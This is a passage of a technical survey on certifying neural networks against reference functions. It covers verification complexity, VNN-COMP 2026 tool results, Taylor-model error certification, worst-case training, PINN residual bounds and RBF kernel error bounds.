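Each term of y₂ is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 therefore exists exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. The construction needs only one hidden layer, so a fast verifier for all such networks would solve 3-SAT fast.

If the common belief is right, therefore, no tool can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. But this limit applies to the worst case as networks grow, and the construction adds an input for each new logical variable, while a typical control network has a small, fixed number of inputs.

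When a network has few inputs, most on-off patterns of its units never occur. Each unit in a single hidden layer switches along a flat boundary in the input space, and m such boundaries divide n-dimensional space into at most C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n) regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i boundaries out of m. With 50 units and four inputs there are at most 251,176 regions, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, conceivable patterns. Solving one linear program per region would be enough to bound the output. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the network's width, though the exponent increases with the number of inputs and the number of layers.

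So the theorem is no reason to expect verification of a small control network to fail. It doesn't guarantee success either, because a polynomial running time with a large exponent can still be too long. Even the hard family is manageable at modest sizes. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them with a limit of about 100 seconds each.

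### Networks with nearly exact interval bounds

Interval arithmetic gives loose output bounds for many networks, but every continuous function has a good network approximation for which the bounds are nearly exact. Baader and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks in 2020, and Wang and colleagues extended the result to most common activations.

For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded domain and any tolerance δ > 0, the theorem guarantees a network N such that, for every box B in the domain, interval arithmetic on N gives a range that contains [l + δ, u − δ] and lies inside [l − δ, u + δ]. Here l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B. When B is a single point, this becomes the ordinary universal approximation theorem.

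The proof constructs the network by cutting the range of f into thin slices and covering the domain with a grid of boxes. For each slice, a sub-network detects which grid boxes the input is in and adds the height of the slice where f is large enough. The detectors are approximate step functions. With ReLU, for instance, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, and scaling up the input makes the rise steeper.

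None of this helps with a network that someone has already trained, because the tightness of the intervals depends on the weights and not only on the function. The following network also computes |x| on [−1, 1]:

M(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for the inner sum, [−1, 1] for the input of the outer ReLU, and [0, 1] for both its output and M. This result is exact, whereas intervals give [0, 2] for the simpler network N, which computes the same function. On [−0.5, 0.5] the interval result for M is still [0, 1], so M is not the network from the theorem. Gradient descent on prediction error does not specifically favor weights like those of M.

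The theorem is more relevant to people who train networks to be easy to verify, since it shows that accuracy and tight intervals are compatible in principle, though not that a network of practical size can have both. Kaulen supplied the competition with image classifiers whose training included interval bounds. On CIFAR-10, his standard network classified 57% of the test images correctly, but provably kept the correct answer under pixel changes of up to 8/255 on only 35%.

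### Where the tools stand

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. The organisers run them on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and scores zero if it gives no answer.

Thirteen tools took part in 2026, compared with seven in the 2025 ranking. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues report the following results, shown here next to those from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*:

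| Tool | Solved, 2026 | Incorrect, 2026 | Solved, 2025 | Incorrect, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 2,575 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | – | – |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | 2,092 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 2,437 | 5 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 | – | – |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 | 1,101 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 1,872 | 2 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 | – | – |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | – | – |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | – | – |
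| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 1,596 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 1,439 | 55 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | – | – |

The totals for the two years are not directly comparable, because the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 and not every tool entered every benchmark. α,β-CROWN, whose team is at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won both years. Vibecheck, the main newcomer, finished second, close behind the winner and well ahead of PyRAT in third. Two people at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

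α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances. Of the 209 it left unsolved, 200 concern image classifiers. Its results on some of the benchmarks show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
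| Linear model of a taxiing controller | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators | 5 | 500,000–68 million | 20 of 21 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 150,000 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The lattice networks are very large but have only two inputs. The vision transformers have about a thousandth as many parameters as the largest lattice network, but they are much harder to verify because they have thousands of inputs and use operations more complicated than ReLU. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input region. Some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which may leave most units stable.

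These results are encouraging for control. ACAS Xu is the best example of progress. The original verification runs on its networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but in 2026 three tools solved every instance within a limit of 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck also solved all 80 instances of a Lyapunov stability benchmark.

The taxiing benchmark comes closest to certifying approximation error. Its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway and includes a generator of simulated camera images. A set of linear formulas approximates the network, each on its own region. Each instance tests whether the network stays within a stated margin of the formula throughout a region. Eight tools that compute sound bounds solved all 60 instances, proving that the margin holds in 59 and refuting it in one. SuperSimple, without splitting, proved 14.

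A 94% success rate in the competition doesn't predict the rate on an arbitrary network. Benchmark proposers choose the networks and time limits, and the participating teams vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. Some proposers also remove easy instances, which makes the competition harder than everyday use. When Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per property on all 60,000 properties of his image classifiers, it ran out of time on 5% of them overall and on 14% of those for the worst network.

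### Incorrect answers

An answer counts as incorrect if the tool declares a false property proved, which is unsound and dangerous, or reports a violation without a valid counterexample, which mostly wastes the user's time. Agate's developer attributes his tool's invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that outputs them. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on one benchmark of sentence classifiers. The competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for both years, so stricter checking of counterexamples in 2026 may explain the increase. α,β-CROWN's one penalty came from SoundnessBench, whose 2026 edition hides counterexamples in only some of its 60 properties.

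A tool that has never been penalised may still be unsound. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while the next best tool proved 123. Nobody refuted any of these claims, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed images for which a standard attack finds a counterexample, so an unsound tool could easily go unnoticed. ACT's penalties on two other benchmarks are a reason to be cautious about its result.

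Some answers that earn points are not proofs. SobolBox searches for the largest and smallest outputs by sampling and optimisation, and its developer calls its positive answers unsound. NNV and n2v can use conformal prediction on large networks, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. An engineer who needs a certificate therefore has to check which method produced the answer, as well as which tool. Even the sound methods usually run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and LeCates and Wu state that Luna's guarantees do not account for rounding error.

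A better safeguard would be a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier's code. A counterexample is easy to check, since anyone can run the network on it. To prove that a property holds, the tool would have to record every branch of its search and why each is safe. Several groups, including NeuralSAT's, are working on such proofs, and the competition organisers hope to make them compulsory eventually, but in 2026 a tool could still earn full points by reporting that a property held, without supplying a proof.

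## How is the largest error against a known function found, reduced and certified?

A verifier can directly bound the difference between a network and a reference function if both are piecewise linear. Most physical models are curved because they contain squares, sines or square roots. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore divide the domain into cells. On each cell, they replace the reference function with a linear function and a proven bound on the error this introduces, so the verifier only has to compare the network with a linear function.

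### Taylor models with a proved remainder

On a cell with centre c, the first-order Taylor expansion of f is its tangent at c. A certified expansion adds an interval, the remainder, that contains the difference between f and the tangent:

f(x) = f(c) + J(c)(x − c) + r(x), with R_min ≤ r(x) ≤ R_max for every x in the cell

Here J(c) holds the slopes of f at c. The network N is within ε of f throughout the cell if no x in the cell satisfies either of these conditions:

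f(c) + J(c)(x − c) + R_max − N(x) ≥ ε
N(x) − f(c) − J(c)(x − c) − R_min ≥ ε

Apart from N(x), both conditions are linear in x. Mathiesen and colleagues pass them to Marabou, a verifier that extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs and accepts linear relations between a network's inputs and outputs.

The network N(x) = 0.5x + ReLU(x − 0.5) approximates f(x) = x² on [0, 1]. It equals f at 0, 0.5 and 1 and is greater than f at every other point in the interval.

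With a single cell, the tangent at 0.5 is x − 0.25, and x² exceeds it by (x − 0.5)², which lies between 0 and 0.25. The verifier therefore uses only the bounds x − 0.25 ≤ f(x) ≤ x. The network is 0.25 below the upper line at x = 0.5 and 0.25 above the lower line at both ends of the cell, so the smallest error bound that one cell can certify is 0.25.

We now split the domain at 0.5. On the left half, the tangent at 0.25 is 0.5x − 0.0625 and the remainder is between 0 and 0.0625, so f lies between 0.5x − 0.0625 and 0.5x. The network equals 0.5x there, so the error is at most 0.0625. On the right half, the tangent at 0.75 is 1.5x − 0.5625 and the network equals 1.5x − 0.5, which gives the same bound. This bound equals the true worst-case error, which occurs at 0.25 and 0.75.

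Two cells are enough here because the cut falls on the network's crease and the tangents have the same slopes as the network. Usually the proof needs many more cells, but the remainder shrinks quickly as the cells get smaller. If M bounds the curvature of f in a cell, the remainder at a distance d from the centre is at most ½Md², so halving the cell's sides divides this bound by four.

### Computing the remainder

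Mathiesen and colleagues build the remainder from the elementary operations in the formula for f. If an operation is concave over the cell, its tangent lies above it, so R_max is zero and R_min occurs at one end of the cell. For √x on [1, 4], this rule gives a remainder of [−0.107, 0], while the curvature formula gives ±0.281. When one function is inside another, the program multiplies the inner remainder by the outer function's slope at the centre and adds the outer function's remainder.

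The concavity rule works even for √x on a cell that starts at zero, where the slope is infinite. No Lipschitz constant exists on such a cell, so the corner method fails. On a cell [0, h], the remainder is about 0.35√h wide. It shrinks slowly as h falls, so cells near zero have to be small. For a benchmark that contains √x on [0, 1], the program certified a network with three layers of 64 units to within 0.03 in about two seconds.

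If f is a ReLU network, it has no second derivative at its creases, so CROWN's linear bounds replace the Taylor expansion. An engineer who knows only a Lipschitz constant L for f can still use flat bounds of f(c) plus or minus L times half the cell's longest side.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses Taylor models for the physical formulas and CROWN for the networks. It avoids Taylor models for the networks because first-order ones relax each layer without regard to the layers after it, so their errors accumulate, and higher-order ones take too much computation. CROWN's backward pass often gives much tighter bounds. Mathiesen and colleagues similarly combine a Taylor expansion with a network verifier.

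A solver for piecewise linear problems cannot directly handle a network with curved activations, so *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) replaces each activation with straight pieces plus a bounded error. More pieces reduce the error but make the verification problem larger, so an algorithm divides a fixed number of pieces among the units to minimise the bound on the total error.

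### Where to split

The program splits a cell if the remainder is wider than ε or if Marabou returns a spurious counterexample. In the example with ε = 0.1, the single cell has a remainder 0.25 wide, so the program splits it without running Marabou. When Marabou returns an input that satisfies one of the conditions, the program evaluates f and N there. If the error exceeds ε, the program marks the cell as uncertifiable and moves on. If not, the linear approximation caused a spurious counterexample, and the program splits the cell.

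If the true worst-case error is below ε, repeated splitting eventually proves the bound, because the remainders shrink to zero as the cells shrink. If the error equals ε, the program may never finish.

The program also chooses which axis to cut, and this is where it saves the most work compared with a uniform grid. It checks each output of f separately and looks first at the inputs that enter that output nonlinearly. Among these it favours the axis along which a small step from the centre causes the largest Taylor error. A simplified jet engine model shows the effect:

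dx/dt = −y − 1.5x² − 0.5x³ − 0.1
dy/dt = 3x − y

The second equation is linear, so one cell covers the whole domain. The first is curved only in x. On the domain [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] with ε = 0.012, cutting x into 16 slices brings every remainder below ε, and y needs no cuts. Covering the domain with square cells of the same width would take 256 cells. Spurious counterexamples can still force further cuts.

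### Results for models of physical systems

A neural abstraction of a system is a neural network that approximates the system's dynamics with a proved error bound ε. If it is a ReLU network, an analyst can study its linear pieces, with a disturbance of up to ε added, instead of the original equations.

The previous method for certifying neural abstractions used dReal, a solver that handles the curved formula and the network together in nonlinear arithmetic. Mathiesen and colleagues compared the two methods on a desktop processor with a limit of one hour:

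| System | Inputs | Hidden units | Taylor method | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| Water tank | 1 | 3 × 64 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 10 + 16 | 4.4 s | 27 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 3 × 64 | 19 s | over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 0.18 s | 39 s |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | 3 × 64 | 95 s | over 1 hour |

The Taylor method certified the full domain for all ten systems with the larger networks, while dReal finished two. Some of these certificates are tight. For the jet engine, ε is 0.012, about 0.3% of the range of dx/dt. The spacecraft result is harder to judge because the benchmark's description gives neither ε nor the domain. The spacecraft system has seven inputs (five states and two controls), some of which enter the equations only linearly.

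Mathiesen and colleagues also certified a bound on the error from compressing one network into another. They trained a network with five layers of 1,024 units to predict the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, 0.02 time units ahead. They then trained a network with five layers of 128 units to imitate the large one, which reduced the number of parameters by 98.4%, from 4,205,571 to 66,947. Proving that the two networks differ by at most 0.6 took 89 hours and required checking 3.5 million cells.

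The bound of 0.6 is 1% of the domain's width, which is 60 units in each variable. But it covers only a single short step, and a chaotic system amplifies such errors, so the bound is of little use for long predictions. Any error in the large network's approximation of the Lorenz system adds to the 0.6.

A further experiment predicted whole trajectories with a Koopman model, which looks for coordinates in which a nonlinear system becomes linear. The test system was:

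dx₁/dt = −0.05x₁
dx₂/dt = −(x₂ − x₁²)

Adding z = x₁² as a third coordinate makes the system linear, because dz/dt = −0.1z and dx₂/dt = −x₂ + z. The network has to learn such coordinates. An encoder maps the starting state to these coordinates, a matrix multiplication advances them one step at a time, and a decoder converts each result back into a state. The output is the starting state and the next 50 states.

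The trained network had a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, or a typical error of about 0.045. With ε = 0.1, however, the program certified only 99.03% of the domain. It found 29 counterexamples, all from two starting states near a corner of the domain, where training data are often sparse. Each starting state produced errors at many steps. The uncertified 0.97% consists of whole cells that contain a counterexample, so the part that violates the bound may be smaller.

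dReal would have returned one counterexample and nothing about the rest. A map of the certified cells is more useful, since an engineer can restrict the model to them or retrain it near the corner. Each certificate also covers all 50 steps from its starting state, so it remains valid if the trajectory later passes through an uncertified cell. The tolerance is fairly loose, though, at a tenth of the domain's width.

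### Training against the worst error

A certified error bound can't be smaller than the network's actual largest error. Mathiesen and colleagues train on random points and add a small penalty for the largest error in each batch. Bemporad trains mainly to reduce the largest error and searches for the points where it occurs.

The maximum of many errors is awkward to minimise, because it has kinks wherever the worst point changes. Bemporad replaces it with a smooth approximation. If eₖ is the error at training point k, the loss is:

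(1/γ) log Σₖ (exp(γeₖ) + exp(−γeₖ))

For large γ the biggest error dominates the sum. With errors of 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.343 for γ = 10 and 0.300 for γ = 100.

The training loop starts by fitting the network to a small set of points. A global optimiser called DIRECT then searches the domain for the input with the largest error. It divides the domain into boxes, evaluates the error at their centres, and subdivides the boxes that are large or have high errors. The loop adds the resulting input to the training set with its correct output and trains again. It stops when the largest error is below a threshold or the budget runs out, and keeps the best network from all rounds because the error can rise from one round to the next.

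Bemporad's main test for control is a predictive control law with four inputs: two states, a target value and the previous command. The system is awkward because its output first moves in the wrong direction after a command. The exact law's optimisation problem has 21 variables and 80 constraints. He trained the same small network, with layers of 20 and 10 units, in three ways:

| Training | Points | Mean squared error | Largest error found | Time |
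|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared loss, random points | 100,000 | 0.00062 | 0.399 | 70 s |
| Smooth worst-case loss, random points | 100,000 | 0.00053 | 0.398 | 79 s |
| Smooth worst-case loss, searched points | 2,000 | 0.00029 | 0.065 | 2,233 s |

The search reduced the largest error by a factor of six using a fiftieth of the points, though it took about 30 times as long. Changing the loss alone barely reduced the largest error. One likely reason is that γ = 10, Bemporad's default, is small for errors of this size. An error of 0.4 then has about 120 times as much influence on the fit as a typical error of 0.023, but 100,000 typical points together still outweigh it. In the searched set, up to half the points come from places where an earlier version of the network had its largest errors.

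Where no constraint is active, the exact law is a known linear formula. Bemporad blends the network with this formula so that the error there is zero. He also clips the output so that the command never changes faster than the limit allows.

Bemporad got weaker results for a pendulum with a stiff spring, using networks with ten ReLU units to predict its angle and speed 0.1 seconds ahead. The largest errors were 0.081 radians and 2.64 radians per second. The speed error is more than half the highest starting speed in the domain, 5 radians per second, though he reports it as a relative error of 5.67%. A controller designed to tolerate an error that large at every step would have to be very cautious.

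### Bounds that vary with the input

A single bound ε applies to every input and to errors in both directions. Searching separately for the largest overestimate and the largest underestimate can give a tighter interval. In the x² example, the network's output is never too low and at most 0.0625 too high. Subtracting 0.03125 from the output centres the error around zero and halves the worst case without retraining.

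The bound can also depend on x. Bemporad trains another small network, the envelope E(x), to stay above the recorded errors while being as small as possible on average. The envelope may still be too low between the recorded points, so the optimiser searches for the largest ratio between the true error and the envelope:

κ = max over x in X of |f(x) − N(x)| / E(x)

The final bound at x is the smaller of κE(x) and the constant bound. For the approximate control law, such a bound can be narrow where the network is accurate and wide only near the difficult inputs.

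The same search can ensure that a simple constraint replacing a complicated one never accepts a point that the complicated one forbids. After training, the optimiser finds the forbidden point that the simple constraint accepts by the widest margin, and Bemporad tightens the constraint by slightly more than that margin. He used this method to fit a polygon inside a nonconvex two-dimensional set, with a correction of 0.078.

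### Is a finite search a proof?

All these bounds assume that the optimiser has found the true maximum. Bemporad gives a proposition for when it stops early. If f and N have Lipschitz constants, then for any tolerance δ > 0 there is a number of iterations T after which the worst-case error is at most the largest error found plus δ.

The proof relies on DIRECT sampling every part of the domain as densely as desired if run long enough. It will then evaluate a point within δ/K of the worst input, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the error, and the error at that point is at most δ below the maximum. The proof is correct, but it gives no value for T, and the optimiser's output doesn't show whether a particular run has reached T.

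In the experiments, Bemporad limited each search to 2,000 evaluations. The control law's domain measures 6 × 6 × 2 × 5, so 2,000 points spread as evenly as possible would still leave some inputs at least 0.33 from the nearest point in the maximum norm. With K = 1, the error could rise by 0.33 over that distance, five times the reported maximum of 0.065. Proving the maximum to within 0.01 with evenly spaced points would take about 2.25 billion evaluations. DIRECT instead concentrates its points in promising boxes, which makes it more likely to find the worst input but leaves the rest of the domain less well covered.

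A finite run of the optimiser is therefore a very good test, but it does not certify the bound. The figure of 0.065 is only a lower bound on the worst-case error. Bemporad calls the result a guaranteed bound but concedes in the conclusion that the guarantee depends critically on finding the true global maximum, and that global optimisation scales poorly with dimension. The same weakness affects κ and the safe-side correction. If the optimiser misses the worst forbidden point, the tightened constraint can still accept that point.

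The obvious remedy is to combine the two methods. The search produces an accurate network and a realistic value for ε, and branch and bound with proved linear bounds then checks the network against that value. Mathiesen and colleagues suggest choosing ε from the largest error seen in training. Bemporad's reference control law is piecewise linear, so its slopes can be computed. The blended network is harder to check because it multiplies two piecewise linear functions, which gives a curved product. Standard encodings for ReLU networks do not cover this product, but a Taylor remainder would.

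### When the reference function is the solution of a differential equation

Sometimes nobody can evaluate the reference function. For example, the temperature in a metal bar is the solution of the heat equation, and in most cases no formula for that solution exists. A physics-informed neural network learns such a solution by minimizing a loss that measures how badly its output violates the equation at sampled points.

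This violation, called the residual, can replace the missing reference function in a proof. Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in Numerics*, work this out for the heat equation:

∂u/∂t = κΔu, with u = g at time 0 and u = 0 on the boundary

Here Δ adds up the second derivatives in space and κ is the rate at which heat spreads. (It has nothing to do with the κ in Bemporad's envelope.) Let v be the network's approximation. The error v − u obeys the same heat equation, with the residual acting as an unwanted source of heat and v − g as the starting temperature. Since heat spreads out and leaves through the boundary, the error cannot grow beyond what these two supply:

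max over t of ‖u − v‖ ≤ (√d / (π√κ)) · ‖∂v/∂t − κΔv‖ + ‖v(·, 0) − g‖

Here d is the number of space dimensions plus one for time. Every term on the right can be computed without knowing u. The inequality requires the approximation to be exactly zero on the boundary, which Haugen and colleagues ensure by multiplying the network's output by a function that vanishes there. Their algorithm also requires bounds on the derivatives of g and an activation smooth enough for third derivatives, such as max(0, z)³, which rules out ReLU.

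The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of an integral of squares. On the left, the integral is over space, so the result bounds the average error across space at the worst moment, but not the worst-case error at a point.

Computing the norms requires a proof, because sampling the residual at many points does not bound it between them. Haugen and colleagues therefore use exact formulas for the network's derivatives to bound how fast the residual changes within each cell of a grid. If the resulting bound is above the target, the algorithm halves the cell size and recomputes the bound. For a single network, the algorithm may never stop, even if the network is accurate.

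Their numerical example uses one space dimension, g(x) = sin(πx) and a network with two layers of 100 units. At the finest resolution, the grid had 3.2 billion cells and the computation took about ten hours on a graphics processor. The squared norm of the residual was 0.0000134, with a proved margin of 0.0000006, but the squared norm of the mismatch at time 0 was much larger, at about 1.03.

Putting both figures into the inequality gives an error bound of about 1.02. The function sin(πx) has a norm of exactly 1, so replacing the network with the constant zero would give a better bound. The mismatch at time 0 is the actual error at that moment, so the inequality is not too cautious here. Either the network had not learned its starting condition or the published figure is wrong. The example shows that the norms can be computed with certified accuracy, but it does not certify a useful solution.

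A uniform grid is also wasteful. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen, 2026) uses interval arithmetic to bound the integrand from above and below on each box, then refines the boxes that contribute most to the gap between the upper and lower bounds. This gap provably shrinks geometrically with each round of refinement. The method covers the residual inside the domain, and the experiments are in one or two dimensions.

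The largest residual is more useful than the average for bounding the error at every point. ∂-CROWN, described by Gründler and colleagues, extends CROWN's linear bounds to compute a certified maximum of the residual over a continuous domain. For the heat equation, the textbook maximum principle then implies that the error at any point at time t is at most the largest mismatch at time 0 plus t times the largest residual. With a mismatch of 0.005 and a residual of 0.01, the error after one time unit is at most 0.015 everywhere.

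For other equations, the error bound can be much larger than the residual. If the dynamics are dx/dt = F(x) and F has Lipschitz constant K, a residual of at most ρ guarantees only that the error at time t is at most (ρ/K)(exp(Kt) − 1). For K = 10 and t = 1, this bound is about 2,200ρ. The system may amplify errors less than that, but proving it requires more information about F than its Lipschitz constant.

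One application in control is the observer, a program that estimates a system's hidden state from its sensor readings. A KKL observer converts the state into coordinates in which estimation errors decay, and converts the estimate back. The conversion into these coordinates solves a partial differential equation, so a physics-informed network can learn it. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) derives an upper bound on the observer's eventual estimation error from quantities that α,β-CROWN can certify over a bounded region. On two standard nonlinear oscillators, the certified bound was above the error in the representative simulations. Extending the result to systems with control inputs and to higher-dimensional systems is future work.

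## What can be proved about radial basis function networks?

Most tools for ReLU networks rely on the networks being piecewise linear. A radial basis function (RBF) network with Gaussian basis functions is not piecewise linear, so a finite list of on-off patterns cannot describe it and a mixed-integer program cannot encode it exactly. Other properties partly make up for this. Each basis function has a significant effect only near its centre, its derivatives have simple formulas, and with fixed centres and widths, the network's output is linear in the weights.

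### How steep a sum of Gaussians can be

Write a Gaussian unit of height 1 as φ(x) = exp(−r²/(2σ²)), where r is the distance from x to the centre c. (This σ is the width in the earlier formula divided by √2.) Moving directly away from the centre, the unit's output falls at the rate

(r/σ²) · exp(−r²/(2σ²))

This rate is zero at the centre, peaks at r = σ and then dies away. Its peak is exp(−½)/σ, or about 0.607/σ. Adding up the units gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole network:

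K_N = 0.607 · Σᵢ |wᵢ|/σᵢ

For 20 units with weights of size 0.5 and σ = 0.2, this comes to 20 × 0.5 × 0.607/0.2, or about 30.

Like the sum for hyperbolic-tangent units, this one treats every unit as steepest at the same point, which is impossible if the centres are spread out:

| Distance from centre | Height | Slope × σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| σ | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| 2σ | 0.135 | 0.271 |
| 3σ | 0.011 | 0.033 |
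| 4σ | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

Suppose the 20 centres lie in a row, one σ apart. At any point on the row, the units' absolute slopes add up to at most 2.1/σ, so the network's slope is at most 0.5 × 2.1/0.2, or about 5.2. This is about a sixth of the first bound, and it is tight, because a network whose weights switch from −0.5 to 0.5 halfway along the row reaches it. Extending the row to 200 units raises the first bound to 303 and leaves the second at 5.2.

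The second derivative of a single unit is at most 1/σ² in any direction, so the network's gradient has a Lipschitz constant of Σ|wᵢ|/σᵢ². For the 20 units, this is 250, or about 33 if the calculation accounts for their spacing. Zakrzewski's second-order grid bound can use either value. Such constants can be calculated for any finished network, including one whose centres and widths came from evolutionary training.

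### Gaussian units in verification tools

A Gaussian's range over a box is easy to compute exactly, because it depends only on the nearest and farthest points of the box from the centre. For a unit with centre 0.5 and σ = 0.2, inputs in [0, 0.1] are between 0.4 and 0.5 away, so the output lies between 0.044 and 0.135. Adding the ranges of all the units gives a sound bound on the network, though a loose one, for the same reason interval arithmetic is loose for ReLU networks.

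Linear functions can also bound a Gaussian unit. The Gaussian is a decaying exponential in the squared distance, which is convex, so a tangent lies below it and a chord lies above it between its endpoints. The squared distance is a sum of convex squares, so tangents and chords also bound it between linear functions of x. Branch and bound on the inputs can then tighten the result, but splitting on units never makes the problem exactly linear.

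Most of the published work is about other networks. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), the vast majority of research on verifying trained models concerned neural networks, most commonly with ReLU activations, and a small number of methods covered support vector machines. *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* (2023) reports that automatic theorem provers also mostly handle piecewise linear activations, because standard solvers accept them. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel computes a weighted sum of Gaussians plus a constant, so methods that support this kernel should carry over to RBF networks. A nonlinear solver such as dReal can handle exponentials too, but it was already slow on small networks. Without published benchmarks, it is hard to say how large an RBF network today's tools could verify.

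### Bounding the error between data points

RBF networks also have their own error bound, which does not require a formula for the reference function f. It applies when the network N has one unit centred at each data point, all units have the same width, and the weights make N equal f at every data point.

Let φ(x, z) be the height at x of a bump centred at z, and let Φ be the matrix of these heights for all pairs of data points. If the vector y holds the values of f at those points, the weights solve the linear system Φw = y. The network also has a norm, which measures how hard the bumps have to work to produce the function:

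‖N‖² = wᵀΦw = yᵀΦ⁻¹y

The norm is large when f changes sharply over a short distance. For two data points one σ apart, the norm is 1.12 if f equals 1 at both, and 2.25 if f equals 1 at one and −1 at the other. If the points in the second case were a tenth of σ apart, the norm would be 20. The functions with a finite norm, including limits of infinitely many bumps, make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS).

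Suppose f belongs to this space and its norm is at most Γ. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, prove that for every x in the domain:

|f(x) − N(x)| ≤ P(x) · √(Γ² − ‖N‖²)

P is the power function, which for Gaussians is P(x)² = 1 − φ(x)ᵀΦ⁻¹φ(x), where φ(x) lists the heights of all the units at x. P is zero at the data points and approaches 1 far from all of them. It depends on where the points are and not on the values measured there, so an engineer can see where the planned points are too sparse before taking any measurements.

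The proof is short. Add x to the data, along with the true value f(x), and interpolate again. The squared norm rises to

‖N‖² + (f(x) − N(x))²/P(x)²

An interpolant has the smallest norm of any function that passes through its points. Since f passes through all of them too, this sum can't exceed Γ², and rearranging gives the bound.

For the two data points with f = 1, the network's value halfway between them is 1.10 and P is 0.17. With Γ = 2, the error there is at most 0.29. One σ beyond the second point, P is 0.74 and the error bound grows to 1.23. Without noise, adding a data point never widens the interval at any x.

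To turn this into a single ε for the whole domain, the engineer still has to bound P between test points. This is manageable with few inputs because P is a known function built from Gaussians.

### Noisy measurements

With noise, passing through every measurement is a mistake. Kernel ridge regression instead trades closeness to the data against a small norm, and its result is again a weighted sum of bumps at the data points. If each measurement is wrong by at most a known amount δ, the error bound of Maddalena and colleagues has three parts:

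P(x) · √(Γ² + Δ − yᵀΦ⁻¹y) + δ · Σᵢ |aᵢ(x)| + |N(x) − Ñ(x)|

The first part is the old bound, with Δ correcting for the largest amount by which noise could have inflated the measured norm. The second part covers the worst combination of noise, using a(x) = Φ⁻¹φ(x), which gives the influence of each measurement on the interpolated value at x. The third part is the distance between the smoothed network N and the network Ñ that interpolates the noisy data. Replacing the first part with P(x)Γ avoids computing Δ and made the bound only slightly looser in the paper's experiments.

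More data no longer helps everywhere, because crowded points can make the influences aᵢ(x) large and amplify the noise, especially near the edge of the domain. The old interval stays valid, so the engineer can keep the overlap of the old and new ones. In a two-dimensional test with noise of up to 0.5, 625 points on a regular grid gave an average error bound of 2.10, about 4% of the function's range. The same number of random points gave 3.60, with high peaks at the borders, and adding 44 points along the edges reduced the average to 2.66.

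Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, limit the noise by its total energy, meaning that the squares of all the measurement errors add up to at most E². For any τ > 0, f(x) then differs from φ(x)ᵀ(Φ + τ²I)⁻¹y by at most

√(Γ² + E²/τ² − yᵀ(Φ + τ²I)⁻¹y) · √(1 − φ(x)ᵀ(Φ + τ²I)⁻¹φ(x))

Choosing the best τ separately for the upper and lower limits at each x gives the tightest interval that these assumptions allow. The interval is still valid if the search for τ stops early. If each error has its own limit, a bound by Scharnhorst and co-authors is tighter, but it requires solving an optimisation problem to completion at every x, and the number of variables grows with the number of data points.

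These bounds hold even if the noise is biased or correlated. In simulations with up to 1,000 measurements, Lahr and colleagues found that their bounds were much narrower than a standard 99% probabilistic bound when data were scarce. With plenty of data, the probabilistic bound was narrower than theirs because independent errors average out. If the errors are not independent, for example because they share a constant bias, they may not average out, and the narrower interval can be misleading.

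### Where does the norm limit come from?

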